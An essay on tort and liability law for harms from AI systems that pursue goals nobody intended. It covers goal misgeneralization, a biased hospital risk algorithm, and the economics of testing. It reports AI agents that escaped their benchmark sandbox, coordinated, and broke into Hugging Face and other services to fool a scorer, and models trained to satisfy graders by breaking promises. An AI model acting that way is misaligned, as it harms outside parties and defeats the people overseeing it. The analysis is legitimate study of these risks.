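# Legal liability when an AI system causes harm by pursuing a goal no one intended

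## How can a system cause harm by pursuing a goal that nobody chose?

Legal liability is the obligation to answer in court, usually by paying money, for harm done to somebody else. Courts developed most of its rules for human conduct, and many of those depend on what the defendant meant to do. These rules fit artificial intelligence badly. Engineers train a modern AI system on examples or on a score instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so the goal it ends up pursuing can differ from what anyone at the company had in mind. The firm that trains a system (the developer) and the firm that uses it on people (the deployer) may be the same company, or two companies that have little contact. Either way, when the system hurts somebody by pursuing an unintended goal, it's possible that nobody meant the victim any harm.

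A firm can still be held liable under negligence, strict liability, product liability or indirect discrimination law without proof that anyone intended the harm. How well each applies to a learned goal depends a good deal on how the system acquired it.

### How training leaves the goal open

Training is a search for settings that fit. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, gives a small example: a program that must predict how fast people run a mile from their height, weight and age. It starts from a formula,

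predicted time = A × height + B × weight + C × age,

and works through hundreds or thousands of recorded runners, adjusting A, B and C until the predictions come as close as possible to the real times. Suppose that most of the tall people in the records happen to belong to a running club. The fit will then give height the credit for what the club's training did, and nothing in the records will show the mistake. It comes out only when somebody applies the formula to tall people who never run.

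The systems that end up in court are far larger, but the same thing can happen to them. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most AI agents, a system tries out actions, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same score. Which goal the system learns then depends on something incidental, such as which is easier to learn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the features of the disease, an approach that worked on its training data.

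The hospital's identity was a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what its makers wanted. Sometimes people who cannot measure what they care about tell the system to predict or maximise something they can measure. In other cases people specify the right goal, but the system learns a proxy that works just as well throughout training and departs from the intended goal in new conditions. This is called misgeneralization. The difference matters legally because a claimant can attack the choice of a bad target, which is a human decision and often a written one, but may find no such decision behind misgeneralization.

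### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent on a simple platform game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the left of the screen and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same score in training as getting the coin.

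In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training could have settled whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", because the rewarded object was both.

Langosco and colleagues define "pursuing a goal" in a way that does not require the system to have a mind. They compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new setting. One is that the agent is optimising some reward, and the other is that it is a device following a pattern. Misgeneralization has occurred when the agent scores badly on the intended reward but the first explanation, on average, makes its behaviour more probable than the second does. An agent that is merely incompetent in new conditions does not qualify. The distinction matters for harm because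 an incompetent system causes accidents, whereas one that stays capable can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But somebody has to think of moving the coin first, and ordinary test scores may not show that it is needed. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could have come just from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, but without the baseline, the standard agent's score would look like partial success. The agent itself doesn't give much warning either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization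 With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents using methods that relied on their internal state asked only after things had gone wrong. Trinh and Nguyen suspect that the internal state does not represent the coin at all.

Language models can also learn a proxy that is harder to remove, which is to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty;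 the other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader increased during training. These were intermediate versions without safety training, and the result does not carry over directly to any model the public has used.

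It does show why the CoinRun remedy may fail. In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere was enough to separate the two goals. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full marks on any new cases the developer adds, because the same grader scores them.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

In the best-known case of real harm, people had chosen the proxy. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, examined one such algorithm, which was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients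 at or above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment in the extra-help programme, and those between the 55th and 96th were flagged for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said.

The software predicted health care costs as a convenient stand-in for illness, since sick people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the same level of illness did not produce the same bills. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients also tended to pay for more active interventions, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes, so even equal spending did not mean equal need. The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. In the very high-risk group, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses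 than white patients with similar scores.

Using a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to a summary by NIHCM, an American health policy foundation. They also tested several algorithms with other targets, measuring how much each reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. Afterwards they offered health organisations free help in finding and removing the same fault elsewhere.

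Comparing the software's scores with the patients' actual health was enough to discover all of this, without anyone examining the software's internal workings. The vendor or a large hospital system with the same records could have made the same comparison.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, a goal that no one had written down led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

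Neither barrier held. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.

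In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead, in August, that most of the agents already had the right text, by a shortcut. In their account, the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the text, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. This account rests on about 1,300 transcripts, though the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read them and warn that they may have missed errors. OpenAI's own August report is consistent with this account, and adds that the scorer in use made no such check and that the operation was "for no improvement on evaluation score".

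Hugging Face was the main outside victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. It had to pay to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

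The evidence about where the goal came from is decent but incomplete. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, an internal one that it never meant to release. Training then reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Wijk and colleagues could not check this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with the company. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a finding that reflects badly on its own training, and experiments by Højmark and colleagues make it plausible. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

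OpenAI concluded that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, according to the technology news site CyberScoop. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those messages. These dates will matter to a court that asks what the company should have known.

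Somebody chose cost as the hospital algorithm's target, and the software predicted cost, but nobody chose the effect on Black patients. The ExploitGym instructions, by contrast, stated the right goal and ruled out the shortcut, and the pursuit of a passing score by any available means seems to have arisen in training. The break-in is a less clear example than CoinRun, because if training rewarded cheating, the reward that people designed was partly at fault.

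### Why tests of intent rarely reach these harms

An injured party (the claimant) seeks compensation by bringing a civil claim, or lawsuit, against the party it blames (the defendant). The claimant normally carries the burden of proof, which means showing that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Much of the evidence about a trained system is in the developer's files. The claimant obtains it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and occasionally also punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard of a risk.

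Fraud, most serious crimes and intentional discrimination require a guilty state of mind. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, a person intends a result if his purpose is to bring it about or if he knows with substantial certainty that his conduct will do so. Bathaee, who takes that definition from a standard treatise, argues that such tests fail in three settings when an AI system has learned its behaviour.

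Some legal tests depend on whether the defendant wanted the unlawful effect. Bathaee imagines a trading program whose designer gives it access to a Twitter account and one instruction, to make a profit. The program learns to repost news before and after its trades, a share price collapses, and investors sue for manipulation. The designer can truthfully say he planned none of this. In a real case, a jury convicted Michael Coscia of placing phantom orders with a conventional program. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", but there is no such request to use as evidence of intent when a system finds its own strategy.

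Other legal tests depend on the defendant's reasons. American securities law generally treats house valuations as opinions, and a false opinion is actionable chiefly when the speaker did not believe it. This makes it hard to hold a bank liable for publishing an AI system's wrong valuations if the bank believed them. An investor can also claim that the bank omitted something important about how it reached the valuations, but must then show which factors the system underweighted, and may have no way of finding out.

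In the remaining setting, intent determines whether the claim can start. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone who challenges a neutral law under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee must prove that the government meant to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough. Courts often dismiss claims of this general kind early because the claimant has not alleged facts about intent, and the claimant may then never see the documents that would have supplied those facts.

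Intent is hard to prove in both of the real cases. Choosing cost as a target does not show that anyone meant to keep sick Black patients out of a programme. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". That would be damning in an employee's email, but it proves little about intent when software writes it, because the legal question is what the people behind the software wanted, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents to attack.

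In 2018, Bathaee assumed that the workings of a trained system would mostly stay closed to inspection. That assumption has weakened, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's fault from the outside, and Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning. His conclusion about intent still holds even when a system can be inspected, I think because proving what the system was pursuing does not prove that any person wanted it to.

 

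Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to this framing and argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" misleads tort law, because harm reaches people through applications that humans build and run. The hard part, in Kim's view, is tracing causation through so many people. Both cases support this, since people picked cost as the target and people launched tens of thousands of agents at a benchmark with many impossible tasks. But the objection does not solve the problem with the intent tests, because it shifts attention to whether those people behaved acceptably, which is a different thing to prove from intent.

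The second half of the tort definition can still establish intent, because it covers knowledge that harm is substantially certain. A firm that tests its system, sees that harm is almost certain to follow and proceeds anyway is closer to committing an intentional wrong than a firm that never tested.

Four doctrines impose liability without requiring intent. Under negligence, a defendant must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it caused however much care it took. Under product liability, the makers and sellers of a defective product must pay for harm the defect causes. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Deliberately using a stand-in for race is direct discrimination, which is a separate claim.

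## When does the threat of liability make a firm want to know what its system has learned?

A firm can often find out whether its system has learned a proxy, as outside researchers did with the hospital algorithm. But testing costs money, and a firm that finds a fault may have to pay to repair it or be held liable for harm already done. Whether liability makes testing worthwhile depends on what the firm would pay if it didn't test, which varies considerably between legal rules.

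The standard analysis comes from the economics of accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) illustrates it with an accident that would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the accident has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, so care and expected loss total 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though high care would prevent more accidents. Shavell assumes that people choose whatever costs them least, and usually that they are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to a certain bill of $10,000.

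Everyone in that example knows the odds. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered someone who doesn't know whether an activity is dangerous and can pay to find out. A developer with a newly trained model is in much the same position.

### A one-in-ten chance of a harmful proxy

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has learned a proxy that will cause $50m of harm to outsiders once the model is in use. A $1m test would show whether it has. Retraining the model to remove the proxy costs $8m and prevents all of the harm.

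If the developer releases the model untested, the expected cost to society is 10% of $50m, or $5m. If it retrains without testing, the cost is $8m, which is probably wasted. If it tests first and retrains only if the test finds the proxy, the expected cost is $1m plus 10% of $8m, or $1.8m. Testing is best, and would be worth doing at any price up to $4.2m, because the developer then spends the $8m only in the one case in ten where retraining is needed.

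Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, stress that information has value only if it arrives before the decision it bears on. If a court establishes exactly what the model had learned only after the harm has occurred, it may compensate the victims but cannot prevent the harm.

### What the firm pays if it doesn't look

The developer compares its own costs, which may be quite different from society's. The table gives its expected costs under three rules, assuming for now that victims can always prove their case and the developer can always pay.

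| Rule | Release untested | Test, and fix if needed | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5m | $1.8m | Testing |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer actually knew | $0 | $1.8m | Not testing |
| Negligence, with a duty to test | $5m | $1.8m | Testing |

Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so its costs match society's and it picks the option that is best for everyone. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability leads to the right amount of both investigation and care. It is also easier for courts to apply, because they need to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence they must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008).

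Under negligence, a developer's incentive to test its model depends on whether failing to investigate counts as careless. Suppose the court asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it actually knew. A developer that did not test knew only of a 10% risk of $50m in harm, an expected loss of $5m. Reasonable care did not require it to spend $8m to avoid that loss, so it was not negligent in releasing the model, and the victims bear the cost of any harm. A developer that tests and finds the proxy knows that $50m of harm will follow, so it must spend the $8m and gains nothing from having tested.

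Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this the "actual information" rule. Under this rule, testing in the example costs the developer $1.8m and saves society $3.2m, which contradicts their conclusion that under negligence a firm always gains more from information than society does. They assume in their formula that victims are compensated whenever the firm is uninformed, but a firm that meets this standard without testing compensates nobody.

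The result reverses if failing to test is itself a fault. A developer that skips the test then pays for whatever harm follows, as it would under strict liability, so it tests. A court can create the same incentive without asking whether the developer tested, by comparing what the developer did with what a fully informed one would have done. An informed developer would have retrained the faulty model, so one that released it unchanged is negligent and pays. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "unconditional" negligence. Claimants don't have to prove what was in the firm's files, but the rule can be harsh when information is expensive. If the test cost $6m, society would be better off without it, yet a developer that sensibly skipped it would still owe $50m whenever the proxy turned up. A "conditional" version avoids this by expecting firms to have the information only when it was worth its price.

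Negligence can also lead to too much testing. Suppose a test costs $4m, and retraining removes most of the harm but leaves $10m of it. A developer that has tested and retrained has taken due care, so under negligence the victims bear that $10m. Testing then costs society $5.8m on average, more than the $5m expected loss from doing nothing. The developer pays only $4.8m of that, which is less than the $5m expected liability it would face without testing, so it runs the test. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, found the same pattern in legal advice about future liability. Demand for such advice is optimal under strict liability and excessive under negligence.

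For learned proxies, poor tests are probably a bigger worry than too many tests. The example assumes that the test always works. Suppose instead that a developer with a duty to test can choose a $1m test that never finds anything, and that the court accepts it as adequate. The developer's expected cost falls from $1.8m to $1m, because it never has to pay for a fix. Under strict liability, the same test would leave it with an expected cost of $6m, because it would still pay for the harm. How well a duty to test works therefore depends on how well courts can tell a serious test from a token one. This is hard for courts when the ordinary score of an agent that ignores the coin can look like partial success. Shavell similarly argues that negligence fails to control any behaviour that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care, and he gives research and development as an example.

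### When victims cannot trace the harm, or the firm cannot pay

Under strict liability, a developer's incentive to test depends on whether it has to pay for the harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell points out that this incentive is weaker when victims may never sue or the firm may be unable to pay in full.

Suppose victims can trace only one such harm in five to the developer responsible. Releasing the model untested now costs the developer a fifth of $5m, which is $1m. Testing still costs $1.8m, so the developer prefers not to know. A duty to test doesn't help, because a developer that nobody identifies pays nothing for breaching it. With these numbers, testing is cheaper only if victims can trace more than 36% of such harms.

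A developer with only $10m of assets reaches the same result even if victims trace everything. It can't pay more than it has, so a 10% chance of a $50m judgment costs it $1m on average. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, it affects any firm with less than $18m of assets. The largest AI developers could easily pay $50m, so for harm on this scale tracing matters more to them. The asset limit matters more for start-ups and small deployers, or for any firm if the harm is large enough.

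The textbook answer to poor tracing is to raise the damages. Shavell explains that if a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, a court can restore the incentive by multiplying each award by 1/q. Here that means awarding five times the damages, or $250m for $50m of harm. But a developer with less than $90m would still save money by not testing, because it couldn't pay enough of the larger award.

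Apart from liability, the risk of losing many customers may lead a developer to test its product for faults before they are exposed, but customers leave only if they hear about the harm. If one harm in five comes to light, testing is cheaper only when the developer stands to lose more than $40m of business on top of the damages. Customers may also have little at stake themselves. A hospital buys the software, but the patients whom the software passes over have no contract with the vendor and no say in the purchase.

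### When somebody else bears the cost

Most firms insure against liability, and insurance changes the comparison even if victims can trace every harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research finding that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside directors of companies had to pay out of theirs in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. Insurance doesn't protect a firm completely, because insurers usually renew policies annually and can charge more after a bad year.

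Insurance can make ignorance attractive by turning an uncertain bill into a fixed one. The economists Keith Crocker and Neil Doherty showed this for negligence in 2000, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle extended the analysis to strict liability and to several versions of negligence. Suppose liability is strict and the cost of the fix rises from $8m to $35m, perhaps because the developer would have to retrain the model from the beginning. Testing is still slightly better on average, at $4.5m against $5m. But an untested developer can buy full insurance for a premium of $5m, the expected harm, and know exactly what it will pay. A developer that tests will pay $1m if the result is good and $36m if it is bad, because liability insurance covers harm to other people and not the developer's retraining costs. A cautious developer may well skip the test and buy the insurance.

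Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of receiving bad news "classification risk", because the test sorts the firm into a low-cost or high-cost class. This risk deters testing only if the firm's aversion to it outweighs the average saving from testing. With the original $8m fix, the saving is $3.2m and the worst outcome is a $9m bill, so only a very cautious developer would prefer not to know. A large company is less likely than a start-up to fear a single $36m bill.

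Bajtelsmit and Thistle conclude that when an insured firm chooses ignorance under strict liability, society is better off too. They count the firm's exposure to risk as a real cost, and they assume that damages fully compensate the victims. That assumption may well hold for a company whose servers were damaged, but it is harder to accept for patients who went without treatment. Without it, the case for leaving an insured firm in ignorance is much weaker.

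A different kind of policy would remove the problem. Under the one Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, every firm pays a premium that includes a share of the cost of repairs, and a firm that tests, finds danger and makes the repair gets its cost back as a rebate. With the $35m fix, the premium would be $3.5m and the rebate $35m. A developer that tests then pays $4.5m whatever the result, which is less than $5m. A developer that skips a necessary repair has no cover. The insurer has to be able to verify that the firm tested and made the repair. Conditional negligence also avoids the problem, and is the only one of Bajtelsmit and Thistle's negligence rules under which an insured firm can never do worse by finding out.

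Liability can fall on another firm as well as on an insurer. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an AI firm that decides how much to invest in accuracy and an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to use the system and whether to check its answers. If the expert is liable for harm to clients, she has the right incentive to check, but liability gives the AI firm no reason to improve the system. If the AI firm is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may use the system partly to shift the blame. They find that the expert should be liable only when getting her to check is critical. As the technology improves, checking matters less and the case for holding the AI firm liable grows stronger. An improvement can also backfire if it leads experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

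Their model covers errors that an expert can catch by checking one answer at a time, but a learned proxy may not be detectable that way. Any single risk score from the hospital algorithm could look sensible to a doctor, and the fault appeared only when researchers compared thousands of scores with the patients' health. Finding such a fault requires records that a deployer may hold and access to the system that a developer controls. If one of them bears all the liability, the other may have little reason to cooperate.

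### A firm's tests as the claimant's evidence

In practice, testing can raise the chance of a successful claim against the developer, which the discussion so far has treated as the same with or without testing. The test results may be the best evidence the claimant ever gets. The fullest account of this problem comes from writing on toxic chemicals. A person exposed to a substance may develop cancer decades later, and many things cause cancer, so the claimant needs scientific research linking the product to the disease in order to win. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research and has the most to lose from it.

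Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts were in effect penalising safety research. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability for slow-acting harms, because neither victims nor government programmes were likely to do it instead. A manufacturer that did investigate might give claimants the evidence of causation they lacked, and even exemplary testing did not reliably protect it from lawsuits. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. She attributes this partly to the liability rules and partly to failures of markets and regulation, so the figure doesn't show how much testing better rules would produce. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation*, published the same year, argues similarly that as long as claimants had to prove that a substance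 could cause their illness, firms gained by leaving the question unstudied.

Test results can also prove what the firm knew. If a developer finds that its system has learned a harmful proxy and carries on anyway, the results are evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of the conscious disregard that justifies punitive damages.

In the worked example, this hardly matters if the developer tests before release and retrains, since no harm follows, but it matters a great deal if the model is already in use. Suppose the fix again costs $8m, liability is strict, and half of the $50m harm has already happened when the developer considers testing. Victims can trace one harm in five without a test, and every harm with one, because the test supplies the proof. If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is $1m, as before. If it does, it pays $1m for the test plus a 10% chance of paying $8m for the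 fix and $25m for the past harm, for an expected total of $4.3m. Of that, $2m is added liability that arises only because the test created evidence. Testing would reduce the total expected cost to society from $5m to $4.3m, but would more than quadruple the developer's own.

The comparison with chemicals fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner makes an exception for harms that appear at once, and for "signature" harms so rare and distinctive that they point to a single cause. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to these exceptions. Hugging Face could see that intruders had entered its systems, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by leaving its agents unexamined. The hospital algorithm looks much more like a slow-acting chemical. A patient who missed out on extra help would probably never learn that a score was involved, let alone that it measured cost.

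A firm can find out more by testing an AI system than by testing a chemical. Wagner separates preventable uncertainty, which remains because nobody paid for the research, from questions that science cannot answer. She quotes a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a cancer risk is below one in a million. A developer can run a model on a very large number of altered cases without using animals or putting patients at risk. More of the uncertainty about learned proxies should therefore be preventable, which weakens the excuse for not testing. Some of it may not be preventable yet, as with models that have learned to satisfy their grader.

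### Testing, recording and disclosing

In the economic models, the firm makes a single choice about whether to find out, and the court can verify whatever it needs to. Real firms decide separately whether to run a test, whether to keep a record of the result and whether to tell anyone outside the firm, and a rule that encourages one of these may discourage another.

A written record of what a developer learns about its system can help or hurt the developer, depending on the liability rule. If courts judge developers by what they actually knew, the record is the claimant's best evidence, and a developer whose engineers find a fault but write nothing down may look the same as one that never tested. If the law imposes a duty to test, the developer needs the record to show that it complied. Under strict liability, the developer's knowledge doesn't affect whether it must pay, but a claimant who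 obtains the record through discovery can still use it to prove causation.

Some of the recording happens automatically with AI agents. METR and Redwood's investigators could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning. A developer still chooses how long to keep such transcripts and whether anyone reads them. Having transcripts also makes it harder to say what a company actually knew. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw the agents' messages weeks before the attack, but that its leaders missed their significance. A court that judged the company by its actual knowledge would first have to decide whose knowledge counted.

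Liability does least to encourage disclosure. The developer that tested a model already in use, found the proxy and retrained the model still has $25m of past harm to answer for. If it tells the victims, it owes them $25m. If it stays silent and there is a one-in-five chance that they trace the harm anyway, it can expect to pay $5m on average. A duty to test does not remove this $20m incentive to stay silent, because the developer has already tested. Punitive damages could remove it, since a jury is likely to punish a company that knew and kept quiet. But with a one-in-five chance of exposure, the punitive award would have to reach $100m before silence cost as much as disclosure. The developer also gains nothing when its disclosure helps others. The hospital algorithm was typical of its industry, so a vendor that found and published the same fault in its own product would have alerted its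 competitors to the fault in theirs without being paid for it.

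## Can negligence law reach a harm the developer says it could not foresee?

In negligence, reasonable care depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected the kind of harm that occurred. A developer whose system pursued a goal nobody chose can therefore argue that nobody could have expected the resulting harm.

The answer depends heavily on how one describes the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a general-purpose model to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Described narrowly, the harm is that this model broke into those accounts, which hardly anyone could have foreseen, but described broadly, it is that a model pursued a goal by means its makers would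 forbid, which anyone who follows the field knows sometimes happens. Both descriptions are accurate, and American law has no settled rule for choosing between them. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

### Where foreseeability enters a claim

A negligence claimant must prove injury, duty, breach, factual causation and what American lawyers call proximate cause, which sets the scope of liability. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) traces how American courts use foreseeability to decide three of these elements.

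| Stage | What the claimant must show | Who usually decides | What the defendant must have been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care | Judge | Depends on the state |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would | Jury | A risk of harm, but not the exact injury |
| Factual causation | The lack of care made the difference | Jury | Nothing |
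| Scope of liability | The injury was close enough to the risk the defendant created | Jury | Harm of the same general kind |

The states differ most over duty. Oregon's courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when deciding whether a duty exists, and courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons weigh against one. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the case could end before reaching a jury.

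At the breach stage, the classic test is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Juries seldom do the arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of $50m of harm made the expected loss $5m. A reasonable developer could therefore decline to spend $8m on retraining an untested model, but would be careless not to test first, because testing first costs $1.8m on average.

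The formula also helps show how generally a court should describe the harm. Suppose the 10% is made up of 200 possible unintended goals, each with a 0.05% chance of appearing. Each goal alone has an expected loss of only $25,000, which would not justify spending $1.8m. But if a single test can look for all 200, a court should compare its cost with the whole $5m. A general description is therefore fair when one precaution covers the whole range of goals described. If every goal needed its own expensive test, a broader description would not identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

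At the last stage, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. British courts are often generous to people who have suffered physical injury. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was badly burned in an explosion. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. American courts use similar language but may still reject a claim if the chain of events was sufficiently unexpected.

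### Abungu's argument from design choices

Bathaee asked in 2018 how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee behaviour that a system's own builders cannot. Abungu replies that the builders chose designs that made the behaviour hard to foresee. Engineers work by abstraction, which means specifying a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. When AI developers use reinforcement learning, for example, they specify a reward and leave the system to find its own methods. They also choose large neural networks over simpler models because the networks perform better, and accept that they are harder to explain. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that developers should not be excused from liability by unpredictability they accepted in exchange for performance.

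Abungu builds on two other legal scholars. Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch also focuses on the category of harm, and thinks negligence law needs refinement but not an overhaul. Weil's proposal concerns the scope of liability, whereas Abungu would mainly change the law of duty, because a judge can end a case early by finding that the developer owed no duty.

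Abungu's proposal covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. Courts would keep the existing rules wherever those let claimants establish foreseeability fairly easily. Where the rules for duty are more demanding, courts would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable, and would deny a duty on policy grounds only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Juries would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and the scope of liability. The heart patient's family could therefore establish a duty without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error, but would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

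Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is inherent in complex systems. He answers that developers could reduce it, and that ignoring known risks is a choice. Another objection is that AI companies already spend heavily on interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. He regards this as a late attempt to repair a problem the companies created. A third is that everyone in the industry builds systems this way, but he answers that an industry's usual practice can itself fall short of reasonable care.

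The argument works better for opaque systems than for learned proxies, which can also appear in transparent ones. Bathaee's formula for predicting mile times has only three numbers, but a reader still can't tell from them that the formula attributes the effect of a running club's training to height. A simple decision tree trained to predict health costs would have had the same fault as the hospital algorithm. Forcing developers to use simpler models could therefore greatly reduce performance without removing the proxy. Abungu's point about ignoring known risks is stronger, but it mostly concerns whether the developer looked for the fault, which is a question of breach.

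### Does foreseeability still limit anything?

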